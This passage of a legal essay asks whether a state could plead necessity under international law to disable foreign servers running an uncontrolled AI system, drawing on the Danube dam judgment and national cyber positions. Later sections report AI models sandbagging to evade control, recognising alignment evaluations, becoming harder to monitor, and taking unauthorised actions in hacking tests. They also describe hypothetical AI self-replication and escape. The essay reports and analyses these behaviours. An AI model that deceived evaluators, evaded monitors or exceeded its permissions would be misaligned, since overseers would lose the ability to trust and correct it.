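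Rule 26 omits the conditions that a state must not seriously harm others' essential interests and must not have contributed to the emergency, but the experts include both in their commentary. In *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, Schaller therefore finds no substantial discrepancy between Rule 26 and Article 25. Spáčil (2022), in *Plea of Necessity*, agrees and treats all the conditions of Article 25 as part of the rule. That would include the bar on pleading necessity when the obligation itself excludes it, which Rule 26 also omits.

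Still, a legal adviser with only 12 hours may read the rule and skip the commentary. The rule's wording alone would let the acting state cut power to the whole data centre if nothing milder would work, whatever the effect on the 20 hospitals. A state whose own company had built the AI system and failed to contain it could also plead necessity as freely as a state with no connection to the system.

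The phrase "in response to acts" could make Rule 26 narrower than Article 25, which requires only a peril and so can cover a natural disaster. If "acts" means the conduct of people or governments, Rule 26 might not cover an AI system acting without anyone's orders. The experts based the rule on Article 25 and had no obvious reason to narrow it, so the wider reading is probably right. But a government facing such an emergency would be safer relying on Article 25 directly.

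### What authority the Manual has

The experts wrote the Manual at the invitation of the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), a research and training centre in Estonia. They spoke for themselves and not for their governments. They adopted every rule by consensus, presented the rules as existing law, and said they had tried hard to keep out their views on what the law should become. International courts can use such expert writing to help determine what the law is, but it does not create law. The Lieber Institute's *Noteworthy Releases of International Cyber Law Positions* (2020) credits the Manual with a great contribution but describes a "significant grey zone" that only states can authoritatively clarify, through their conduct and published positions.

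Schaller doubts that the Tallinn Manual's commentary on Rule 26 only restates existing law. In 2017 he knew of no state that had invoked necessity in response to a cyber incident, which left only older cases about ships, seals and debts as precedent. The Manual's experts nevertheless took a position on when the last chance to act makes a peril imminent, but they left open whether necessity can justify the use of force.

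The Manual gains influence when governments adopt its language. Norway's statement on necessity includes the words "whether cyber in nature or not", which appear in Rule 26 but not in Article 25. Costa Rica acknowledges that academic projects such as the Manual guided its position. This makes the evidence partly circular, because the experts said they were describing law that states already accepted, and some states have since drawn on the Manual to describe that law.

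In 2021 the CCDCOE began work on a third edition of the Tallinn Manual, partly to take account of what states had said and done since the second. The new edition could matter a good deal for necessity, because Rule 26 was written before any of the government statements described below, the earliest of which dates from 2019.

### What governments have accepted

At least nine governments have said that necessity can apply to cyber operations. The CCDCOE's online collection *Plea of necessity* quotes eight of them, and the ninth is Costa Rica. Their statements range from a single sentence to a few paragraphs.

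The Netherlands gave the fullest account in 2019. It considers the electricity grid, the water supply and the banking system to be essential interests. The damage must be imminent, "objectively verifiable" and more than an inconvenience, but it does not have to be physical. The Dutch government suggests that the loss of virtually the entire internet or severe shocks to the financial markets might qualify. A state does not have to establish where the damage came from or whether another state is responsible.

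The acting state in the example has a strong case on the first condition, since the AI system is threatening its electricity. It would have more trouble meeting the "objectively verifiable" requirement if its forecast of a blackout rested on secret intelligence. The Dutch text is also inconsistent about harm to other states. Its list of conditions rules out "serious interference" with another state's essential interests, much like Article 25, but a later sentence rules out any interference with those interests. Under the stricter version, even a brief interruption to the hospitals' records might defeat the plea.

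Germany's 2021 statement allows "active counter-operations" in some situations where a state could not use countermeasures or self-defence. Under the statement, a government can show that an interest is essential by pointing to the infrastructure under threat or the kind of harm, and protecting citizens from serious physical harm is always an essential interest. Germany also proposes a sliding scale, on which the peril can be less grave if the interest is more important to the basic functioning of the state. This scale, which does not appear in Article 25, would help a government that feared for its power supply. Germany would let a state act before it knew the origin of the cyber operation or the full extent of the damage, but the state should keep trying to find out who was responsible.

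The Czech Republic's *Position paper on the application of international law in cyberspace* (2024) likewise accepts damage that is not physical and that nobody has yet fully assessed. It also requires the evidence reasonably available at the time to clearly establish the peril. This is a sensible test for the 12-hour forecast. A court would ask what the acting state could have known that day, so a forecast that later proved wrong would not automatically defeat the plea.

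France is more guarded. In 2019 its defence ministry wrote that France "does not rule out" invoking distress or necessity against a cyberattack that falls short of an armed attack but seriously endangers a vital interest. Any measures it took would have to "remain peaceful" and could not seriously harm a vital interest of the state concerned. France has more reason than most states to keep the plea available because it takes a strict view of sovereignty.

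Japan accepts the plea where a state meets the requirements of Article 25. Sweden accepts it under strict conditions and warns that it will "only rarely be available", a phrase from the International Law Commission's own commentary. Switzerland describes the core of the plea without using the word "necessity". Costa Rica, where ransomware attacks disrupted public finance, social security and healthcare in 2022, lists necessity among the grounds that apply to cyber operations. It also holds that an operation can violate sovereignty if it stops an operating system from working as intended, so the acting state would probably need to plead necessity if it shut down 400 servers in Costa Rica.

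The table compares the eight governments in the CCDCOE's collection on points that would matter in the example. The row for Norway uses that country's full statement, which covers more than the passage in the collection.

| Government | Can non-physical damage be enough? | Can a state act before it knows who is responsible? | Does contributing to the emergency rule out the plea? |
|---|---|---|---|
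| Netherlands (2019) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| France (2019) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Germany (2021) | Yes | Yes, but it should keep investigating | Only through a general reference to the Articles |
| Japan (2021) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Yes, by reference to Article 25 |
| Norway (2021) | Not addressed | Yes | Only through a general reference to Article 25 |
| Switzerland (2021) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
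| Sweden (2022) | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed |
| Czech Republic (2024) | Yes | Not addressed | Not addressed |

Only the Netherlands spells out that a state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the emergency. The other governments probably do not mean to drop this condition, since most refer to the Articles or to strict conditions. But they have said little in public about emergencies that start in the acting state, as an AI emergency easily could.

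The governments also describe the effect of a successful plea differently. The Czech Republic writes that the state "acts in conformity with international law", and the Netherlands calls necessity a justification. Norway says the act is still "in principle" a breach but the state bears no responsibility for it, and Sweden speaks of excusing non-performance. These differences in wording may not be deliberate, but *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) links the exact legal nature of the plea to the practical question of whether a state that is not itself in danger may help with the response.

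### Norway's third-country example

Norway's position comes closest to the worked example. Norway describes a case in which someone uses infrastructure in a third country for an internationally wrongful cyber operation. The injured state may then, "under certain conditions", launch its own cyber operation to destroy or disrupt the first one, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty. Norway adds that the plea doesn't require attributing the original operation to a particular state. It describes the plea as temporary non-compliance with obligations "of lesser weight or urgency", which implies some weighing of the two sides' interests.

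Lahmann illustrates the idea with a fictional emergency in which technicians notice violent pressure changes in the pipeline that carries gas from Norway's Troll field to the coast. They expect it to burst within hours, releasing large amounts of methane and threatening the gas supply at the start of winter. Security specialists find malware in the control system and trace it to a server in a town near Moscow. They cannot tell who owns the server, but they could destroy it with their own malware. Norway's position would allow the government to do this without proving that Russia was behind the operation or had failed in a duty to stop it.

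In both cases a government has hours to protect its energy supply and cannot show that the host state is at fault. In the worked example, the acting state has asked the host state for help and learned that it will come too late, which strengthens its plea, whereas nobody in Lahmann's scenario contacts Moscow. However, the data centre in the worked example also serves hospitals and a payment system, which weakens the plea.

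An operation is "internationally wrongful" only if a state is responsible for it, so Norway's example, read literally, covers an attack by a state that nobody has identified yet but not one by an AI system for which no state is responsible. Norway's general definition is wider and requires only a grave and imminent peril of any kind. A state acting against such a system should therefore rely on the definition and use the example as an analogy.

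Lahmann expects the plea to be particularly relevant for smaller states that lack the surveillance networks to identify an attacker quickly. This partly answers the complaint that necessity serves only powerful states, but a state that cannot trace an attack may also be unable to disable a server abroad.

### Governments that leave the plea out

*Denmark's Position Paper on the Application of International Law in Cyberspace* (2023), introduced by Kjelgaard and Melgaard, covers retorsion, countermeasures and self-defence but does not mention necessity. Neither does the CCDCOE's *National position of Ireland (2023)* (2023). However, neither government rejects the plea. Denmark addresses only selected issues and accepts that the general rules of state responsibility apply in cyberspace. Ireland says that its paper is not exhaustive and that the Articles on State Responsibility largely reflect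 customary law.

The CCDCOE's collection on necessity quotes neither Austria's nor the African Union's 2024 position, but it also omits Costa Rica, so an omission is weak evidence that a government hasn't addressed necessity. According to the CCDCOE's *Applicability of international law*, the African Union holds that states must combat malicious and criminal cyber operations by non-state actors. If a host state neglected that duty, the acting state might have a case for countermeasures and rely less on necessity.

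The European Union adopted a declaration on behalf of its members in November 2024. A survey by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu, described in ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, found that 17 of NATO's 32 members had issued their own positions by early 2026 and that another ten were covered only by the EU declaration. The survey lists a narrow plea of necessity among the responses open to an injured state. Kasper and Veersalu caution that silence on an issue does not signal agreement, so not all 27 can be counted as supporters. At least six of the 17 have endorsed the plea in their own words.

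New Zealand offers an alternative to the plea. In its 2025 statement, summarised in CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* (2025), it says that sovereignty does not prohibit "necessary measures, with minimally destructive effects" against the harmful activity of malicious cyber actors. On this view, as on the British one, a careful shutdown of the 400 servers might not breach any obligation, although "malicious" is an awkward word for an AI system. The acting state would still have to show that the measure was necessary and did little damage, but the host state would lose the protection of Article 25's other conditions, including the one on contribution.

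### Whether the statements cover an AI system

None of the statements on necessity mentions AI. They may still cover it, since Denmark and Costa Rica both say that international law applies regardless of the technology involved. However, most of these governments were writing about attacks. France refers to a "cyberattack" and Germany to "malicious cyber operations", terms that suggest a person or government intends harm. An AI system could black out a country without intending harm, while pursuing some other goal.

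The Dutch statement is the easiest to extend to AI emergencies, because it focuses on the damage and does not require the state to know its precise origin. Still, an attack by an unknown party is different from an incident that the state knows nobody launched. A government that wants the plea to cover AI emergencies would do better to say so before one happens, when it can also consider how the same rule would apply to data centres on its own territory.

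### Why statements without practice are weak evidence

Customary law depends on state practice as well as statements. Spáčil wrote in 2022 that no state had yet invoked necessity in the cyber context, and as far as is known no government has publicly defended an operation on this ground since. Some may have carried out such operations in secret, but secret operations do little to build custom because other governments cannot accept or protest against them without knowing about them. Kasper and Veersalu point out that cyber operations are often covert or deniable, so in many cases published positions are the only public evidence of how a state interprets the law.

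Lawyers count official statements as a form of state practice, but such statements are easy to make. A government that writes about necessity in a position paper tends to imagine itself as the victim of an attack. A host state's reaction after a foreign agency had shut down part of a data centre on its territory would be more revealing, but there is no public example of that.

Only nine states are known to support the plea. They make up less than 5% of the UN's members, and seven of them are European.

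A defender of the plea could reply that it belongs to the general law of state responsibility and needs no separate support for each new technology. That is a good answer to the claim that necessity does not exist in cyberspace, but it is less convincing on details that the older cases do not settle, such as Germany's sliding scale or the Dutch view of financial shocks. It also depends on the general rule being secure, and Sloane has shown that the practice behind Article 25 is thin. Lahmann accepts that the plea's status in custom is still somewhat uncertain but sees the recent statements as a sign of general acceptance. That seems right about the plea's existence but premature about governments' particular interpretations of it.

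Governments' statements matter more politically. A participant at a roundtable that the Council of Europe cites said that stating a national position "has consequences in real life and influences States' conduct". If the data centre were in the Netherlands, the Dutch government could hardly deny that an electricity grid is an essential interest or insist that the acting state first identify a culprit. It could still question the forecast or argue that border filtering would have worked. Norway would find it awkward to argue that its sovereignty always rules out such an operation.

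Governments can revise their positions. New Zealand expanded its 2020 statement in 2025, and Estonia plans to update its own. But a host state would persuade few other governments if it abandoned its published view of necessity just after another country had relied on it.

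## Grave and imminent peril

A host state can accept necessity as a valid plea and still deny that the acting state faced a grave and imminent peril. Hungary lost on this point, among others, in the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997), which concerned dams on the Danube. Hungary alleged a future danger that scientists disagreed about, so the case is a better guide to AI emergencies than the older incidents involving ships and seals.

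### The dams on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build a system of dams and locks on about 200 kilometres of the Danube between Bratislava and Budapest. They wanted hydroelectric power, easier navigation and flood protection. The plan included a 720-megawatt power station at Gabčíkovo in Czechoslovakia and a 158-megawatt one at Nagymaros in Hungary. The two governments agreed to split the cost equally, run the works as "a single and indivisible operational system", and protect the river's water quality and the surrounding nature.

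The plan was to run Gabčíkovo mainly at times of peak electricity demand. A reservoir at Dunakiliti would store water and release it through the turbines in surges, and the Nagymaros dam would even out the water level downstream.

Work began in 1978. In 1983 the two states agreed to slow it down at Hungary's request, and in February 1989 they agreed to speed it up again. Three months later, after intense criticism at home, Hungary suspended work at Nagymaros, where the dam had hardly been started. In July it also suspended work at Dunakiliti, where the dam was 90% complete, and in October it abandoned Nagymaros for good. Negotiations failed, and in October 1992 Czechoslovakia dammed the Danube on its own territory and sent most of the water to the Gabčíkovo power station. Slovakia inherited the dispute when Czechoslovakia split up, and it and Hungary asked the Court to decide who had broken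 the law.

Hungary pleaded a "state of ecological necessity". It argued that the project would leave only a trickle of water in the old riverbed, lower the groundwater across a large plain and wipe out the plants and animals that lived there. It also argued that the river below Nagymaros would cut deeper into its bed and reduce the yield of the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. Slovakia replied that Hungary was far too pessimistic and that changes to the design and operation of the works could largely solve these problems.

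### Why Hungary lost

Both sides accepted draft Article 33, the 1980 version of Article 25, as the test. The Court had "no difficulty" finding that Hungary's natural environment was an essential interest, but the rest of the plea failed.

The Court held that the "uncertainties" Hungary had repeatedly raised about the project, however serious, "could not, alone, establish the objective existence of a 'peril'". A peril is a risk, so the damage need not have happened yet. But the state has to establish the peril at the time it acts, and "mere apprehension" of a possible one is not enough.

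The Court equated imminence with "immediacy" or "proximity" and said that it requires far more than possibility. It added that a danger in the distant future can still be imminent once a state has established that the danger is "certain and inevitable", a qualification that lawyers have argued about since.

The dangers Hungary cited did not meet that standard. Those linked to the reservoir at Nagymaros depended on how much the power station would run at peak times, and the two governments had not yet settled the final operating rules. Around Gabčíkovo, the damage would have come from slow natural processes whose effects were hard to assess. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences weakened Hungary's case in June 1989 by reporting that it could not evaluate the environmental effects without more data, and that a reliable forecast would take at least five years of monitoring after the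 Gabčíkovo works were finished.

The two sides submitted what the Court called "an impressive amount of scientific material". The judges left open which side's scientists were right, because the danger was too uncertain even on Hungary's evidence.

The threat to Budapest's drinking water was more pressing, but much of it did not come from the project, because people had already deepened that part of the riverbed before 1980 to extract building materials. Hungary could also have dealt with the danger in other ways, by regularly tipping gravel into the river below the dam or by treating river water for drinking, and the higher cost of treatment did not matter. The dam at Dunakiliti stood on Hungarian territory, so Hungary had some control over how much water reached the old riverbed.

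The Court also found that Hungary had helped bring about the situation "by act or omission". Hungary had signed the treaty after many technical studies, asked for the works to go more slowly and then faster, and stopped them three months later. It therefore could not have relied on a state of necessity even if one had existed, so the Court did not have to consider whether Hungary had seriously harmed an essential interest of Czechoslovakia.

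In the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros case, Hungary's good faith was not in doubt, but it was not the sole judge of whether it faced an emergency. The judgment suggests that a plea of necessity may fail if a government's case for acting is that nobody knows what will happen.

### What counts as an essential interest

The Tallinn Manual experts defined an essential interest as one "of fundamental and great importance to the State concerned". Arimatsu and Schmitt stress that the test is objective but depends on the country. A port may be essential to a state that imports most of its food and medicine by sea, but perhaps not to a neighbour that imports them by road.

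A government cannot make something an essential interest just by labelling it "critical infrastructure". *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures* cites Sarah Heathcote's view that states must to some extent agree that an interest is essential. States agree fairly broadly about electricity. In 2014 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States all identified energy as a critical sector, along with communications, healthcare, transport and water. The Netherlands has named the electricity grid in its statement on necessity. The acting state in the worked example should meet this condition easily.

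Article 25 also covers interests of the international community as a whole. In the Danube dam judgment, the Court recalled that the environment matters to all of mankind, "including generations unborn". By the same reasoning, protecting people from an AI system that nobody controls would surely qualify as such an interest.

The requirement that an essential interest be at stake is very easy to meet in AI cases, because almost any serious fear about advanced AI concerns something essential. The plea therefore depends mainly on whether the danger is grave and imminent. A state that claims many countries are in danger should be able to get at least one of them to check its evidence.

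### How grave the peril must be

Gravity depends on the scale and effects of the expected harm. The Tallinn Manual requires a threat that would destroy the interest or make it "largely dysfunctional", and excludes inconvenience and minor disruption. A nationwide blackout lasting days would clearly be grave enough, but a ten-minute power cut in one district would not.

Indirect harm also counts if it is foreseeable and reasonably likely, according to Arimatsu and Schmitt. The acting state could therefore count failing water pumps and hospitals without power as part of the peril. The harm does not have to reach the level of an armed attack. Arimatsu and Schmitt admit, though, that the effects of cyber operations are often hard to predict. For example, NotPetya, a Russian operation against Ukraine in 2017, spread far beyond its intended targets.

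They also treat gravity as depending partly on how certain the threat is, while Schaller discusses certainty mainly under imminence. Whether certainty falls under gravity or imminence matters less than whether an enormous harm can make up for a low probability. Many arguments about AI risk depend on that trade-off. If human extinction is bad enough, even a small chance of it may outweigh a large chance of a lesser disaster.

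The International Court of Justice held that the danger at Gabčíkovo, "however 'grave' it might have been", was not certain enough to be imminent. Germany's sliding scale would not help a state that relies on an unlikely catastrophe, because it relaxes the required gravity and not the standard of proof. On this reading, a 1% chance of extinction would be a poor basis for pleading necessity, even though it would be an excellent reason to regulate AI.

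### Danger that is near and danger that is certain

Under the Danube dam judgment, a peril can be imminent if it is either close or distant but inevitable. In either case, the International Law Commission's commentary, quoted by Schaller, accepts "a measure of uncertainty about the future", provided the peril is established on reasonably available evidence, a test the Czech Republic has adopted. The Tallinn Manual adds that a state may act only if a reasonable state would act in similar circumstances.

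These statements are easier to reconcile if the law requires more certainty the further away the harm is. A government with 12 hours left may have to act on incomplete evidence. One that fears a disaster in ten years has time to investigate and negotiate, so it should have to present much stronger evidence. The Court did not put it in these terms, but the idea is consistent with both parts of its definition.

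"Inevitable" must also mean inevitable unless somebody intervenes, because there would be no point in acting against a harm that nobody could prevent. Even on this reading, it is hard to call a harm inevitable if it depends on decisions that people have not yet made, such as whether to release a model or how to guard it.

### The last window of opportunity

The Tallinn Manual's test depends less on how soon the harm will occur. It treats a peril as always imminent when the "window of opportunity" to prevent it is about to close. In its example, a state has reliable intelligence that a non-state group will launch a severe cyber operation, and the state might lose its chance to stop the attack if it delays.

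The idea that a state may act early if it will have no later opportunity comes from the law of self-defence, where officials in the United States and Australia have relied on it. Arimatsu and Schmitt think that it suits necessity too. In their view, a state may be entitled to act "however distant in time" the harm is, if the intelligence is reliable and there are reasonable grounds to believe that no later opportunity will arise. This is appealing for AI because a system on 400 servers at one site can be shut down, but the same system spread across thousands of servers in 30 countries may be impossible for anyone to shut down, even if it does nothing harmful for months.

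Schaller objects that the test makes the plea "particularly prone to abuse". A government could easily claim that it had to act early because it would never get another chance, and the claim would be hard to disprove. He doubts that the test is part of the customary law of necessity. He also points out that acting early makes the other conditions harder to meet, because it is harder to show that a distant harm is probable and severe, or that there is no other way to prevent it.

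His objection is strongest against a loose version of the test. Michael Schmitt's version, written for self-defence, is much harder to abuse because it combines the last window with a very high reasonable expectation of attack and a requirement to exhaust other remedies. A closing window is a good reason to act now rather than next week, but it is not evidence that harm will occur. The acting state should have to prove the danger separately.

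The Danube dam judgment also gives some support to Schaller. Hungary stopped work at Nagymaros when construction of the dam had barely begun, which was the cheapest time to stop, and the Court still found no imminent peril. But Hungary could have protected its drinking water after the dam was built, so its window for acting was not really closing. The judgment therefore does not settle whether the test is good law.

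### Caroline Foster's case for more latitude

Caroline Foster, whose work on environmental necessity Schaller discusses, would give states more latitude to invoke the plea when the uncertainty is scientific. In her view, a danger may exist objectively even though science cannot yet prove it, and a peril should count as imminent once a state can reasonably conclude, from all the available scientific knowledge, that it must take preventive action. Ecological damage may take decades to appear but become irreversible much earlier, so a state that waits for proof may act too late to prevent it.

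Foster would be stricter where the harm depends on a person's decision, such as whether to poison a well, than where the uncertainty is scientific, such as whether a chemical is poisonous. People can change their minds, and others can persuade or stop them.

Schaller considers whether this reasoning extends to malicious code. Investigators who find unknown code in a computer system may be unable to tell whether it is meant to spy or to destroy. He accepts that this resembles scientific uncertainty in some respects, but he would not relax the imminence requirement, because states might then escalate conflicts over code that was only gathering information.

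An AI system fits neither category neatly. If nobody is directing it, predicting what it will do is partly a scientific question, and there is no person to negotiate with or deter, so Foster's argument would have some force. But because an AI system reacts to its surroundings, it is much less predictable than a chemical, and researchers know much less about how it will behave. If a company is still training the model, the outcome also depends on many human decisions, and Foster would give states less latitude in that situation.

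### Three versions of the emergency

In the worked example, the blackout is still about 12 hours away. The table shows three variations on that example. No court has decided such a case, so the results come only from applying the rules above.

| What the AI system is doing | Under the Danube dam judgment | Under the last-window test |
|---|---|---|
| Already attacking the grid | Grave and imminent if more serious harm would follow | Same |
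| Copying itself to other servers, with no harm so far | Probably not established | Arguable, if there is strong evidence that serious harm will follow |
| Still in training at a foreign laboratory, feared by experts | Not established on present evidence | Not established on present evidence |

### An attack that has already begun

Suppose the AI system has shut down several substations in the acting state and is moving on to others. The state must still be able to plead necessity, since it would be absurd for it to lose the plea once the harm it feared had begun. The Tallinn Manual experts also think that the plea applies while an operation is under way. The International Law Commission wrote in its commentary that in cases of necessity the peril "will not yet have occurred", which might seem to rule out the plea, but Arimatsu and Schmitt reject that reading because it would prevent a state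 from limiting further harm.

The evidence is also strongest in this case. Control-room records would show which substations had failed, and it might be possible to trace the commands to the 400 servers through network logs. Specialists could still disagree about why the system was disabling substations, but the acting state would not need to know the reason.

The acting state would have to show that a shutdown could still prevent harm. In the Danube case, damage to the riverbed that had largely happened before 1980 could not support Hungary's plea in 1989. If the AI system had already planted code in the grid's computers, and that code could run without the 400 servers, disabling them might achieve little. The state's engineers should check this before anyone acts against the data centre.

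The original example, with 12 hours to go, is somewhat harder to prove. The best evidence would be something like malicious code already inside the grid's control computers and set to run at a particular time. Schaller distinguishes harm that follows automatically, as with a logic bomb, from harm that requires further steps by the attacker. Code on a timer would cause the first kind of harm, which would support the acting state's plea. An estimate based on how quickly the system had broken into other networks would be weaker evidence, because it would assume that the system would continue.

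### A system that copies itself but has harmed nobody

In this version, the AI system is taking over more servers without permission but has not attacked anything. If the number of servers it controls doubled every hour, the original 400 would become 12,800 in five hours, more than the whole data centre contains. There would be very little time to stop it.

That still would not show what the system was going to do. Running on stolen computers costs their owners money, but it does not threaten an essential interest of the acting state. Under the Danube dam judgment, even a reasonable fear of what an uncontrolled system might do later looks very much like "mere apprehension".

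If an AI system began to spread on its own, experts would also have few earlier cases from which to predict what it would do next. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a note by the law firm CMS, summarises a December 2025 report by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. The report found no evidence of AI models spontaneously copying themselves. That finding is a year old, and the break-ins of 2026 show how quickly such findings can go out of date. But Anthropic also found no self-copying in the first three of its own incidents.

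The acting state would need evidence that connects the copying to a particular harm. It might find that the system had collected passwords for power companies, or that it was testing commands on a model of the grid. Records of the system's reasoning might describe an attack, although investigators would have to consider whether those records were reliable. With evidence like this, the state could argue strongly that time to act was running out. Without it, the state would probably have no plea of necessity, though it could still ask for help, warn its power companies and watch the system closely.

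Article 25 does not lower the standard of proof when the response is mild. Some readers will find this too strict, since shutting down 400 stolen servers that nobody is entitled to use does little harm and waiting could be disastrous. That is a serious argument for an international agreement allowing states to stop any AI system that spreads without permission, much as the 1969 convention lets coastal states act against oil spills.

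### Evidence when specialists disagree

In the Danube case, the Court asked whether Hungary's own experts had established the peril, which let it avoid choosing between rival scientists. A court could do the same with AI. Disagreement among specialists would not automatically defeat the plea, but the acting state would struggle to establish a grave and imminent peril if its own specialists had said they did not know whether there was one.

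Published assessments of today's most advanced models show how difficult it could be to establish such a peril. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment (undetected harmful goals or tendencies) is very unlikely across the company's models. It also lists reasons this could be wrong: the models might have stronger covert abilities than the company believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as they get larger, and they might recognise tests more often than the company thinks.

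In October METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published an outside review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. The reviewers agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

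That criticism would prove much less than a government needs to justify acting. The reviewers said that Anthropic had not shown its models to be safe, not that the models were dangerous. In a dispute over safety regulation, it may be right to make the developer prove safety, but a state that pleads necessity must prove the peril. The reviewers, though critical, gave a best estimate that the risk was low.

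The review was also limited as evidence. It relied only on Anthropic's internal report, described itself as "relatively lightweight", and was subject to Anthropic's veto over publication, although Anthropic redacted nothing. METR had far more access when it examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but concluded that the models had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold.

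Researchers with access to confidential evidence can still disagree about what it means. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations and left researchers at both METR and Anthropic significantly uncertain. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from the report, to avoid helping competitors. A foreign government would normally know much less than METR did. Its intelligence services might steal some of the missing evidence, but it would then have to interpret material that had left researchers uncertain even with time and permission to study it.

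Another difficulty is that AI systems are becoming harder to monitor, according to findings the UK AI Security Institute published on 2 December 2026. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by reading its actions and its written reasoning about them, so that the monitor can block harmful steps. The institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the underlying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had expected. When the institute tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, in 96% of cases the model considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it otherwise would.

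These findings make a developer's reassurances less convincing. They also make danger harder to prove, because an investigator who cannot trust a model's good behaviour in tests still does not know what it would do elsewhere. Legally, the findings resemble the Hungarian academy's request for five more years of monitoring. They give strong reason to worry and to investigate, but in the Danube case that was not enough to establish a grave and imminent peril.

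A system's past actions are better evidence than a general opinion about its risks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines a test in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions in 9 of 43 runs (about 21%), affecting real people and organisations. But the testers had given the model a hacking task, deliberately connected it to the internet and switched off its usual cyber safeguards. The figure is good evidence that the model would go beyond its instructions under those conditions, but it is not an estimate of how often the model would do so in ordinary use, still less of the chance that it would cause a national blackout.

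Anthropic's much wider search is more reassuring. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no break-ins of similar severity beyond the four it already knew about. However, most of those transcripts probably gave the models little opportunity to break into anything, so the tiny proportion is weak evidence of how a system would behave if it had both the opportunity and a reason to use it. Anthropic's first, smaller search had also missed one of the four. A court should consider this result alongside the 21% figure, and be wary if a government or developer quotes only the one that helps its case.

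In the worked example, the acting state would do best to rely on evidence about the specific system and servers involved. Before acting, it should write down its forecast, the main reasons for doubting it and what would change its mind. Outside engineers should check the forecast, ideally including someone the host state trusts. Even a quick check by two independent teams would help a court decide whether a reasonable state would have acted. If one team disagreed, the state should record the disagreement, because a court will be more suspicious of a unanimous file that the government assembled afterwards.

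### A foreign laboratory training a feared model

In the third version, a company in the host state is training a new model at its own data centre. Prominent experts fear that the finished model could escape human control and cause a catastrophe. The acting state wants to disable the servers before training ends.

*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) cites a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers believed that AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. The paper accepts that there is no scientific consensus on the probability of human extinction from AI, but argues that states must regulate the technology anyway. It relies on the precautionary principle, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing measures against serious or irreversible harm.

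But a duty to regulate AI is very different from a right to disable another country's computers. Precaution allows a government to act before it has proved the danger, whereas the Court required Hungary to establish the danger first. Druzin and colleagues' argument also concerns what states owe people under human rights law, and it would apply equally to the acting state's own laboratories. A government that left those unregulated would look inconsistent if it attacked a foreign laboratory in the name of precaution.

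On present evidence the plea fails because the acting state cannot establish the peril. A general belief that some future model may be catastrophic does not show that this training run will produce one. Even if every expert agreed on a 10% chance of catastrophe, which most people would find intolerable, that would fall far short of "certain and inevitable". METR's judgment that the July models posed a low risk does not cover a more capable successor, but it does not help the acting state establish the peril either. Several human decisions also still separate the training run from any harm. The company could stop the run, strengthen its containment or never release the model, and its government could order any of these.

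The plea would still fail if imminence were read as the last window of opportunity, because the acting state would not have proved that the finished model was going to cause serious harm. The state might argue that it had to act before training finished, since afterwards someone could copy the model and nobody could ever be sure of deleting it. That might well be true, but it would explain only the timing.

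A state's fear of falling behind in AI would be an even weaker ground for pleading necessity. In the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Big Data*, Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen consider whether the United States could sabotage the data China uses to develop AI. They conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to amount to an imminent armed attack, so self-defence would not be available. They do not discuss necessity, but losing a technological lead hardly seems to be a grave and imminent peril to an essential interest either. If it were, any state could plead necessity for attacking a rival's laboratories whenever the rival pulled ahead.

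Corn and Jensen think that carefully designed cyber operations to subtly corrupt AI training data might break no rule of international law, in which case a state would not need the plea of necessity. Shutting down a working data centre is a more obvious breach.

For the plea to succeed, the acting state would need evidence about the particular model. Repeated tests of the model, or of an earlier version from the same training run, would have to show that it could carry out a specific attack on something essential, such as several national power grids. The state would also need strong evidence that the model would attempt the attack outside a test. It would then have to explain how the model could get from the laboratory to its target without any further decision by the company, for instance because the model had already found a way through its containment that engineers could not close. Finally,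 the state would have to show why it could not wait for clearer evidence.

By that point the laboratory would be hosting a system close to escaping, not just training a model that experts feared, and the case would resemble the original example. The strongest objection is that such evidence may arrive only hours before the disaster, or not at all. A model might hide its abilities until it was too late to stop it, and the UK institute's findings make this more plausible than it once seemed. This is a real weakness of the Court's approach, but if suspicion of hidden danger were enough, the plea would be available against every advanced laboratory in the world, including the acting state's own.

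States that find this unacceptable could agree on inspections and on a level of danger at which training must stop. An inspector who can examine the model during training could give the host government a reason to stop the run and give other states evidence they would otherwise lack.

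## The "only way" requirement

A state that has proved a grave and imminent peril must also show that breaking its obligation was the only way to avert that peril. According to Lahmann, most pleas of necessity that courts and tribunals have examined failed on this condition.

### How strict the test is

The International Law Commission's commentary rules out the plea if the state had any other lawful means, "even if they may be more costly or less convenient". In James Crawford's words, "'only' means 'only'". The state must have had just two choices, to let the harm happen or to break the obligation. Under the commentary, other lawful means include cooperation, such as joint action with other states or through an international organisation. A government that asked nobody for help will therefore struggle to pass the test.

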